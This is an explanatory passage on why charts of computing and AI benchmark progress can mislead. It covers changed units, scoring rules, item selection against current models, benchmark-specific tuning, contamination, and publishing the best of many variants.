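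Multiplying the four factors gives exactly 1,000. Only the process factor comes from better manufacturing, which was the basis of Moore's law. If the node names were lengths, the move from 28 nm to 5 nm would have fitted about 31 times as many transistors into the same area, since (28/5)² is about 31. Performance also depends on power and design, so the process factor isn't directly comparable with that figure, but the difference between them is another reason not to calculate with node names.

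The largest factor is a change in the unit. The vertical axis shows operations on 8-bit whole numbers, but the K20X's figure is for 32-bit numbers, which can represent far more values. By Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, an 8-bit multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules of energy, while a 32-bit one uses 3.7. Trained neural networks often work nearly as well with 8-bit numbers, so the change saves energy for someone running a chatbot, but it doesn't help a physicist whose simulation needs 32 or 64 bits.

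The gain from instructions is real for almost all AI work. Fetching and decoding any instruction, along with the numbers it works on, takes about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5 picojoules, so about 95% of the energy is overhead. An instruction that multiplies small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic with the same overhead, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the total. Programs whose work can't be expressed as matrix multiplication don't benefit.

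The sparsity factor depends most on the user. The chip can skip half the multiplications if two weights in every group of four are zero (weights are the numbers a network learns in training). Developers have to prune their model into this pattern without damaging it, and an unpruned model runs at the ordinary speed. An earlier version of the slides, hosted by ACM, lists the A100, the chip before the H100, at 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second normally and 1,248 trillion with sparsity, and the chart uses the higher number.

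For an unpruned model, the gain from the K20X to the H100 is about 500-fold, or about 250-fold if the model also needs 16-bit numbers. These are still huge improvements, and Dally disclosed everything needed to calculate both figures. But someone who sees only the headline will probably think any AI program runs a thousand times faster.

Peak rates can also understate progress on actual work. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of complete models, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first results two and a half years earlier. The chart shows only a 3.2-fold rise between the two chips. Part of the difference came from better software, which by itself made the A100 up to 2.5 times faster.

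A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the line to "5000X in 12 years" with the B200, which is rated at 20,000 trillion operations per second, five times the H100's figure. But the B200's rating is for 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits its rate is half as high, or 2.5 times the H100's. The B200 also consists of two of the largest pieces of silicon that can be made, joined together and sold as one chip, so the gain per piece at the same number format is about 1.25-fold. Dally listed both changes among his factors, and put the twelve-year gain in energy efficiency, the more useful measure for a data centre short of electricity, at 1,250-fold rather than 5,000.

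### Exascale on three tests

Supercomputing has a milestone, exascale, whose public definition has not changed. A computer is exascale if it performs at least 10¹⁸ operations per second (one exaflop/s) on 64-bit numbers in the High Performance Linpack test. The TOP500 project has published a ranking of the world's supercomputers twice a year since 1993.

Linpack solves a large system of n linear equations in which every equation involves every unknown. This takes about

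(2/3) · n³ operations on n² numbers

so for a million equations the computer performs roughly 670,000 operations for each number it stores. It can load a block of numbers and keep its processors busy with them for a long time.

In many scientific problems, unlike Linpack's, nearly all the coefficients are zero. In a simulation of heat flow, for example, each point interacts only with its neighbours. The computer uses each nonzero coefficient for just one multiplication and one addition, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory to supply the next. The HPCG test measures performance on such problems. A third test, HPL-MxP, solves a dense system like Linpack's but does most of the arithmetic with lower-precision numbers and then corrects the answer.

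TOP500 (2026) reports that LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in June, leads the November 2026 list. The top ten have not changed since June. The table gives the four fastest machines' test scores, from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and theoretical peaks, from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), in exaflop/s.

| Machine | Theoretical peak | Linpack | HPCG | Mixed precision (HPL-MxP) |
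|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.736 | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 2.821 | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 2.056 | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.980 | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 11.6 |

LineShine beats El Capitan, the American machine that previously ranked first, by 22% on Linpack and 26% on HPCG, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast in mixed precision. LineShine gains only 3.6-fold from using lower-precision numbers because it has only general-purpose processors, without the accelerators that process such numbers quickly. Which machine is faster can therefore depend on whether it is training a neural network or modelling the climate.

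LineShine reaches 80% of its theoretical peak on Linpack but 0.8% on HPCG, where it would have to be about 45 times faster to reach one exaflop/s. The two benchmarks can also rank machines differently. Japan's Fugaku has less than half of Aurora's Linpack score but is nearly three times as fast on HPCG.

Linpack is still a good basis for a trend, because results from 1993 and 2026 come from the same kind of problem. A bigger danger is that people use the same unit for figures that don't come from the test. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) cites an official who put China's AI computing capacity at 2,592 exaflops. All 500 machines on the list together reach 19.57 exaflops on Linpack, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The two figures aren't comparable, and China does not have 130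 times the computing power of the whole list. As Global Times pointed out, the official's figure isn't based on 64-bit arithmetic, and it also covers the country's AI data centres, few of which appear in the ranking.

### All-or-nothing scoring in AI

The choice of unit in an AI benchmark can similarly make the same improvement look gradual or sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The expected score is p if each correct step earns a tenth of a point, but p¹⁰ if the model earns a point only when all ten steps are right.

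| Accuracy per step | Score with credit for each step | Score if all ten must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |

From the first row to the last, the partial-credit score rises by 15 points and the all-or-nothing score by 49. The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, so an extra percentage point of accuracy per step adds about 1.3 points to the all-or-nothing score at 80% accuracy and 6.3 points at 95%. A model whose per-step accuracy improves at a constant rate will therefore appear to speed up on the all-or-nothing score. Real errors aren't independent, and a model that corrects its mistakes will score higher than p¹⁰, but the curve has the same general shape for many long tasks.

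This arithmetic was behind a dispute about "emergent abilities", a term Wei and colleagues used in 2022 for abilities that larger language models have and smaller ones lack. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps came from the scoring rule. They scored the same arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models in two ways. As the models got bigger, ability seemed to appear abruptly when the whole answer had to be right, but it improved smoothly when they counted how many symbols were wrong. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, involved one of two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss.

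Jason Wei replied that the strict rule is often the one people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Du and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size, and found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until prediction reached a certain quality, even when they used a continuous score. So Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about many of the sharp jumps, but a smoother rule does not remove all of them. A jump can also be informative even if a smoother rule would remove it. An assistant that books a whole trip correctly 60% of the time is far more useful than one that does so 11% of the time, even if their accuracy per step is nearly the same.

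A trend becomes misleading when the scoring rule changes partway along. This can happen with OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark on which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer, because people can report either the share of tasks an agent completes in full (the strict rule) or a score that includes partial credit (the lenient rule). With the invented numbers in the table, an agent that goes from 80% to 90% accuracy per step gains 24 points under the strict rule and 10 points under the lenient one. If someone compares the old agent's strict score with the new agent's lenient score, the gain appears to be 79 points. If they compare the old agent's lenient score with the new agent's strict score, the same improvement looks like a fall from 80% to 35%.

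No formula converts between partial-credit scores and completion rates. An agent that completes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50% with partial credit. An agent that gets halfway through every task also scores 50%, even though it completes none. Distinguishing the two agents requires the results for individual tasks.

### When a new measure is legitimate

People often have good reasons to change a measure. Moore originally counted resistors and other components as well as transistors. Mack notes that some early chips had more resistors than transistors, but later designs needed few resistors, and the number of transistors became more useful.

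A redefinition is legitimate if the people who make it announce it and apply both the old and new measures to the same systems for a while. Noyce's relabelled graph doesn't meet the first condition. Nvidia's chart mostly meets it, since Dally listed his factors on the next slide, but it doesn't meet the second, because he rated the K20X only in 32-bit operations and the H100 only in 8-bit ones. TOP500 meets both conditions by publishing separate rankings for its three tests, with many of the same machines in each.

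One system in common is not enough to join two trends. El Capitan's mixed-precision score is 9.2 times its Linpack score. Suppose TOP500 had dropped Linpack before LineShine appeared and had used El Capitan to convert new results to the old scale. LineShine's 7.92 exaflop/s would have become

7.92 / 9.2 ≈ 0.86

and the fastest machine on the Linpack list would not have counted as exascale at all. The ratio is 3.6 for LineShine and 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4, so no single conversion factor would have worked. Statistical methods can link two tests if enough systems have taken both, but when the ratios differ this much, it is safer to end the old line and start a new one.

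## How choosing test questions against current systems shapes the slope

Most people who build benchmarks choose tasks just beyond the best current systems, according to Thomas Kwa. In a note for METR, he writes that he and his colleagues also concentrate on "tasks that models can't do yet" but could manage within a year or two. They try to keep the tasks equally fair to humans and models, but he admits that selection bias is possible. His colleague David Rein said in episode 47 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that models typically do very poorly on a new benchmark, and that developers then improve them until it saturates.

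New tests are designed to start with low scores because a question that every current model gets right can't separate the models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, now consists largely of such questions. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can't legitimately go much higher.

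A low start also makes the line steeper, though, and some of the extra steepness has nothing to do with better models.

### How scores rise without any improvement

Language models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Let p be the chance that a model gets a particular question right on one attempt, and suppose that the submitted questions have values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1. The model would then score 50% on the whole pool. The designers keep a question only if the model fails it k times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the average p of the questions they keep is

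∫ p(1 − p)^k dp / ∫ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 2)

The unchanged model therefore scores 33% on a fresh run if k = 1, and 17% if k = 4. It scored 0% in the runs used to choose the questions because the designers threw out every question it got right. The rise from 0% is regression to the mean, the same reversal of bad luck that raised the old model from 5% to 11% in the invented case of the 40-point rise.

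A different model can score higher still without being any better. Suppose that on a share r of the questions it has exactly the same chance of success as the old model, and that on the rest its chances are unrelated to the old model's but equally good on average. Its expected score on the kept questions is

r/(k + 2) + (1 − r)/2

| Failures required (k) | Share of questions kept | Score if r = 1 | Score if r = 0.5 | Score if r = 0 |
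|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 11% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The r = 1 column gives the old model's score on a fresh run. If the designers require four failures and the new model's errors are unrelated to the old model's, the new model scores 50% and the old model scores 17%, even though the two are equally good on the full pool. Requiring more failures reduces the effect of luck but puts the old model at a greater disadvantage.

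None of these scores is above 50%, the score either model would get on the unfiltered pool. An equally good model could beat 50% only if it tended to succeed on the questions the old one failed. Item selection can thus explain a rise from zero to near the pool average, but it can't explain a score close to 100% unless the pool was easy to begin with.

The even spread of p probably exaggerates the effect for very hard tests. If p runs only from 0 to 0.2, the model averages 10% on the full pool and about 8.5% on questions it has failed four times. If the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, it still scores zero on a fresh run of the questions it failed.

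### How much models share their errors

The size of the effect depends on r, and Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) provide evidence about r in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took four existing language tests and removed the questions that were easy for one chosen model, repeating this for each of 18 models. One of the tests was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After the researchers filtered it against the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%.

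The scores of all the models fell, so largely the same questions must have been hard for all of them. But the score of the model used for filtering fell most, and in almost every case that model dropped several places in the ranking. Phang and colleagues saw the same pattern in ANLI, a test for which people wrote questions that particular models would answer wrongly. RoBERTa-Large, the target model in the later rounds, scored markedly below chance on the questions from those rounds.

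These models were small by today's standards and did simple classification tasks, so the numbers may not carry over. The results still suggest that r is usually well above 0 and below 1.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 public questions, written by nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several leading models. Text-only questions were tested on six models, four from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right, in case it had guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, and human reviewers then chose the best of these.

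The organisers reran four of the six models on the final text-only questions. If chance had played no part in which questions were selected, the models would have scored almost zero.

| Model | Used to filter questions | Score on text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
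| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% |

Regression to the mean therefore accounted for between 2 and 8 points. Models that weren't used to filter the questions seem to have had only a small advantage. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that came out a few months after o1's preview and performed about as well as o1 on many tests, scored less than a point higher than o1 on this one.

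Guessing matters at this end of the scale too. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. A model that guessed on these and got everything else wrong would score up to

0.24 × 20% = 4.8%

On the full exam, including questions with images, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, probably because the questions had been filtered against current models. Contributors kept multiple-choice questions with a wrong option that the models tended to choose, so a model could gain two points by guessing at random. The organisers warned that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

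By April 2026, according to Lee, Google's Gemini 3.1 had the best score, at 44.7%. Even if selection explained all of o3-mini's 13.4%, which is very unlikely, 31 points would remain unexplained. Those points may reflect test-specific preparation as well as ability, but they can't be regression to the mean. The organisers had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, so by Lee's figure, scores rose more slowly than they forecast, despite the low start.

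Filtering also affects the top of the scale, because models usually fail questions that have a wrong answer key, and the filter keeps the questions that models fail. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and that models correctly answer 80 of the 95 sound ones. The designers keep the other 15 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 25%. Phang and colleagues found something similar in their experiments. When they filtered with a stronger model, human annotators disagreed on a larger share of the remaining questions.

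Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to check a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. *HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the exam's defects into faults in the question, such as missing information, in the answer, and in the worked solution. After two audits and some revisions, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Not all of these answers are wrong, since a reviewer sometimes missed an old paper that settled the matter. If they were all wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and the trend line would flatten there while models kept improving.

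### The three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests got their low starting scores in a different way. Their designers look for whole kinds of task that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, and according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), they do this for every version. In the original test, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle is different, so memorized answers are useless.

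*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. Luck can't explain the low start, because regression to the mean would have raised scores the first time anyone reran the test, and five years of new attempts barely raised them. In 2024 a team called MindsAI scored 55.5% in a competition that limited computing power. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to *Claude Opus 5*, a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

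Selection may still partly explain why scores rose so quickly after 2024. The designers had targeted a weakness that the AI systems of 2019 shared, so a new kind of system that lacked this weakness could gain many points quickly without being equally far ahead on other tasks. This is like a low value of r in the formula above. The final score of 97.5% is still real, because a system has to find the rule in nearly every puzzle to reach it.

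ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. By then researchers had found that most of the original puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning and that a program could solve many by trying huge numbers of rules. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the designers wanted fewer puzzles that such near-trivial methods could solve. They also tested the new puzzles on people, which should have exposed most of the faulty ones that a filter based only on AI failures would keep. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the original version. In the 2025 competition, the winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. MindsAI scored 12.64%, 43 points less than on the original test a year before, presumably because the new test was harder and not because its system had got worse.

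ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, by the figure in the revised version of the ARC-AGI-3 paper. Part of the reason is the scoring rule, which squares efficiency. An agent that finishes a level with ten times as many actions as a person gets

(1/10)² = 1%

In July, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness. An agent that completed every level using about 26% more actions than a person would also score 62.7%, so some of the rise may come from agents learning to take fewer steps on levels they could already finish. Luck in the choice of games can't explain much of the rise, since models from both Google and Anthropic had scored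 0.5% or less on the finished test.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, added a fourth and hardest tier to FrontierMath in July 2025. Professors and postdocs wrote its 50 problems as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch as saying that AI might not solve some of them "for decades". The best score at launch was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

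The two scores come from different sets of problems. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grader for one problem and in the wording of another, and adjusted several models' scores, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, Epoch announced in a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which left 43.

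Two of the problems are public samples, and without them the number falls from 48 to 41. A score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41. We can work out how much of this the corrections could explain by assuming the worst for Astra, namely that it would have failed all 7 removed problems and the original versions of all 12 corrected ones. It would then have scored

(40 − 12) / 48 ≈ 58%

on the original set. The launch score of about 5% amounts to two or three problems, so one lucky answer changes it by about two points. Most of the rise must have some other cause than luck at the start or repairs to the test.

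The corrections matter more over short periods. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* reported that the system of that name had solved 23 of the 48 original problems, or 48%. Epoch's staff entered the problems and the developers never saw them, but the system had no limit on model calls, unlike most earlier entrants. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% (36 of 41) on the corrected set, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on the blog of the marketing agency Digital Applied. On a chart, that looks like a 40-point jump in about a month.

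If all 23 solved problems were among those Epoch left unchanged, the older system would have scored at least 23/41 (56%) on the corrected set, and up to 35/41 (85%) if it could also solve all 12 corrected problems. On that assumption, the corrections could account for 8 to 37 of the 40 points. The totals alone don't narrow this range. Digital Applied does say that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed broadly the same, as one would expect if the errors had held every model back.

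### Charts of ever-faster saturation

People often plot scores from several such tests on one chart, each line climbing from near zero, and conclude that AI is mastering new tests faster and faster. A chart of the tests discussed here would look dramatic.

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% (2023) | about 15 |
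| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% | 44.7% (April 2026) | about 25 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | about 80 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) | more than 120 |

The last column has no common unit, so a point on one test may represent far more progress than a point on another. Lee points out that Humanity's Last Exam is harder than MMLU, but that there is no obvious way to say how much harder.

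How fast scores rise also depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose the ability of the best models grows by a steady 4 units a year. A test whose questions cover 12 units of difficulty, starting just above the best current model, takes three years to saturate. A later test that covers only 4 units takes one year, and its line is three times as steep. If progress speeds up and designers widen the range of difficulty to match, each test will take as long as the last and the chart will hide the acceleration. If designers succeed in writing tasks for models one or two years away, their tests will saturate in about that time, whatever the rate of progress.

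Charts of the time from launch to saturation can also mislead because slow tests launched recently haven't saturated yet. Suppose that half of all tests take one year to saturate and half take five, and that this never changes. For tests launched in 2018, the average is three years. Among tests launched in 2024, only the fast half has saturated by late 2026, so the average for those is one year. A chart of only the saturated tests would therefore show saturation becoming three times faster. To avoid this, an analyst has to include the tests that haven't saturated, as medical researchers include patients who are still alive at the end of a trial.

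*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks, including unsaturated ones. It calls a benchmark saturated when the scores of its five best models are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score anyone has reached. By this definition, 29 of the 60 were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. We would expect this whether progress is steady or speeding up, because older tests have had more time to become saturated. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but this is weak evidence because only 4 of the benchmarks were private.

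The apparent acceleration may still be real. Going from 5% to near-complete success on research-level mathematics in 14 months may well be faster progress than anything MMLU recorded. But we can't establish that from the steepness of the lines without some link between the tests, such as results for the same older models on both.

### The case for hard questions

Designers who included every question regardless of difficulty would get a less biased starting score but a much less useful test. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the variance of its result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. Questions that models have a roughly even chance of answering correctly are the best for detecting small differences between them. A 5% chance is as uninformative as a 95% chance, so a new test on which scores start near zero doesn't separate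 current models well. Its designers accept this because later models will score closer to the middle.

Good questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Paying for questions that every model could already answer would make little sense.

Phang and colleagues recommend evaluating a wide range of models, and not judging a test's difficulty by the scores of the model that helped to choose its questions. They don't conclude that designers should stop choosing hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam follows the first recommendation, and it also filters questions with several models, which spreads the disadvantage among them. Its organisers kept the questions that those models got right on a second run. Removing them would have pushed the starting scores closer to zero through bad luck,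 and later scores would have risen as that luck reversed.

Comparisons between later models mostly avoid this problem, as long as the test's makers did not filter questions with either model or a close relative of either. An analyst can therefore start the trend line at a model that was not used to choose the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the line could start at o3-mini's 13.4% instead of zero, which removes 30% of the apparent rise from zero to 44.7%.

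## How systems are built and picked to score well on a known test

Scores can rise because developers prepare their systems for the test, even if the questions and scoring rule stay the same. This is best documented in computing, where rival companies checked one another's results.

### The matrix300 program

In the late 1980s, computer makers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) to agree on common tests of speed. Its first suite, released in October 1989, had ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, SPEC divided the running time on an old computer, the VAX-11/780, by the running time on the new machine. The overall rating was the geometric mean of these ten ratios.

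One of the programs, matrix300, did nothing but multiply matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a set of teaching notes, reports that it spent 99% of its running time on a single line of code, which made it easy to speed up. Several companies bought or developed compilers (programs that translate source code into machine instructions) that sped up this line with a technique called blocking. A simple program works through whole rows and columns, so by the time it needs a number again, that number is no longer in the processor's small, fast memory. With blocking, the program works on pieces small enough to stay there.

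According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, an improved compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster on an IBM workstation. The program then ran about 730 times as fast as on the VAX, while the others ran between 30 and 140 times as fast. Eight of the ten programs gained essentially nothing. A ninefold gain in one program out of ten multiplies the geometric mean by

9^(1/10) ≈ 1.25

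so the rating rose by about 25% from this program alone.

Blocking was still a real advance. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case called it legitimate and useful in many settings, and objected only that matrix300 had too much weight in the rating. SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992. By then, some machines finished it in under six seconds, and because its input was written into the program, an aggressive compiler could do most of the computation before the program ran. The new suite still included programs that multiply matrices, but they read their input from files. IBM's POWERstation 560 scored 40% lower on the new floating-point tests than on the old ones, and Sun's SPARCstation 2 scored 17% lower, though the two suites also differed in other ways.

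### Intel's compiler

A similar case came to light in 2024. SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had sped up one program, xalancbmk, by using advance knowledge of the test's code and data. This program converts XML documents into other formats, such as web pages. The notice that SPEC attached to existing results, such as SPEC (2023), describes the change as having "narrow applicability" and rules out publishing further results that use it. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks* counted over 2,600 affected results and relayed an estimate that the overall rating for integer programs had gained up to 9%. If all of this came from one program out of ten, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast, since

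1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a server using this compiler with one that had a slightly newer, faster Intel processor and a compiler without the optimisation. The newer server was slower on xalancbmk but faster on the other nine programs. This suggests the optimisation did little or nothing for those nine, although the comparison doesn't isolate the compiler. The optimisation may also have helped some document converters outside the test.

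Such an optimisation can also make later progress look too slow. Suppose the next processor is really 10% faster on every program, but only the old one's rating includes the extra 9%. The published improvement is then

1.10 / 1.09 ≈ 1.01

or about 1%.

### Benchmark specials in databases

Database companies argued for longer about what counted as fair tuning for a test. In the early 1990s they competed on TPC-A and TPC-B, two tests of simple banking transactions from an industry body, the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). In 1992 Oracle introduced an option called discrete transactions in version 7 of its database. A database normally records what data looked like before a change, so that other users can still read a consistent version. A discrete transaction holds back its changes until the end and skips this record. That saves time, but the transaction can't read its own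 changes, and a long query that needs the old version fails.

*Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* (Levine, 1992) reported that Oracle's TPC-B result on one computer rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second between versions 6 and 7. Levine worked for Tandem, a competitor, but he acknowledged that besides using discrete transactions, Oracle had changed how the database looked up accounts and had probably made other internal improvements. The doubling is therefore an upper limit on what discrete transactions contributed.

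It is harder to establish how many ordinary users benefited. Oracle's manual recommended the option for experienced users with large databases and short transactions. In *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), someone who had worked for DEC, another competitor, recalled that DEC couldn't think of a real application that could use it. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, had made the same charge publicly in 1993. According to Tech Monitor, it argued that the remaining safeguards were just enough to run TPC-A.

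Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which was largely true. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, explains that the rules required commercially available software but did not prohibit "benchmark specials", features that improve test results and nothing else. The council banned them in September 1993. It never decided whether discrete transactions counted as benchmark specials, because Oracle withdrew its results instead of testing them against the new rule.

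Applying the ban requires judgment. TPC (2010) lists questions for deciding a case, none of them decisive alone, including whether the feature has severe restrictions, whether the vendor promotes it and whether customers use it. Berenson (1993), in *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, had warned that any such rule would be very subjective. DEC itself had added features inspired by the tests, but only if it could name a class of real applications that would benefit.

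Preparation was only one reason database scores rose. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second and the highest was 3,692, a 111-fold increase. Shanley attributed the increase to poor tuning of the first entry, better hardware and software, fixes for faults the test had exposed, and vendors learning from one another how to run the test. His cost figures suggest that more expensive systems also contributed. Multiplying cost per transaction per second by speed gives a price of about $0.84 million for the first system and $18 million for the fastest. The fastest system therefore cost about 21 times as much, and performance for the same money improved only about fivefold.

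IT Jungle (2004) blamed "precompiling games" for the downfall of two other database tests, both of which used fixed sets of transactions. It reported that the TPC planned to randomise the transactions in their successor.

### Test answers in training data

An AI model can do well on a fixed set of questions because the answers were in its training data. Language models are trained on huge amounts of web text, including pages where people post benchmark questions, solutions and discussions of both. Fodor describes a study which found that GPT-4 had learned five of seven well-known public datasets well enough to reproduce samples from them.

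Developers try to remove test questions from training data by searching for long runs of matching words, but reworded copies can get past this filter. Yang and colleagues showed this in 2023 by training a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) on paraphrased test questions. It scored about as well as GPT-4.

The effect on a trend depends on how contamination changes over time. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share c of the questions and gets the rest right with probability p. Its score is

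c + (1 − c)p = p + c(1 − p)

If p rises from 60% to 80% and c stays at 20%, the score rises from 68% to 84%, a gain of 16 points instead of the true 20. Constant contamination flattens the trend because the better model has fewer wrong answers for memorization to correct. But if c rises from 0 to 20% as the answers spread across the web, the score rises from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24 points. Contamination steepens a trend only if it increases enough from one model to the next.

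### Training on tasks of the same form

A developer can avoid every test question and still train on very similar ones. Fodor cites a study in which training language models on the practice portions of question-answering and reading tests doubled their performance. Training on some tests made the models worse at others. This kind of training also teaches a model the test's format, such as how long the answer should be and which kinds of wrong option to expect.

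AI agents, which use tools and take many steps, train in environments that serve the same purpose as practice questions. Each environment contains a task, the software needed to work on it and an automatic check of the result. The agent attempts the task many times, and training reinforces the behaviour that passes the check. Developers buy these environments from specialised companies. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

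Developers can also generate training tasks that resemble those in a known test. John Yang and colleagues did this openly in *SWE-smith* (2025) for SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair faults in real software. They took working programs from 128 public code repositories, introduced faults that made the programs' existing tests fail, and had a language model write complaints like those a user might file. This produced about 50,000 tasks. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on successful attempts at such tasks, and it solved 40.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the test.

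Tuning an agent to a known test can raise its score even if no answers leak. The developer may have taught the agent to repair software, or to exploit regularities of this one test, such as most of the fixes being short and in Python, and the score doesn't show which.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Developers can also raise a score without any further training, by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose a developer tests n versions that are all equally good. Each score is the true quality q plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The chance that all n errors are below xσ is Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. The expected value of the best score is then

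q + σ · m(n), with m(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs over all x.

| Versions tested (n) | m(n) | Points added if σ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 23 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 38 |

The first few versions add the most points, and going from 27 to 100 adds only 8. A developer who always tests the same number of versions raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope changes if developers test more versions each year.

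The 27 comes from a real case. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed AI models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and a high rank attracts a lot of publicity. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the ratings differed by 17 points. Identical copies differ by 1.13σ on average, so a σ of about 15 is plausible, although one pair is very weak evidence. On the site's scale, a 30-point advantage means winning about 54% of votes.

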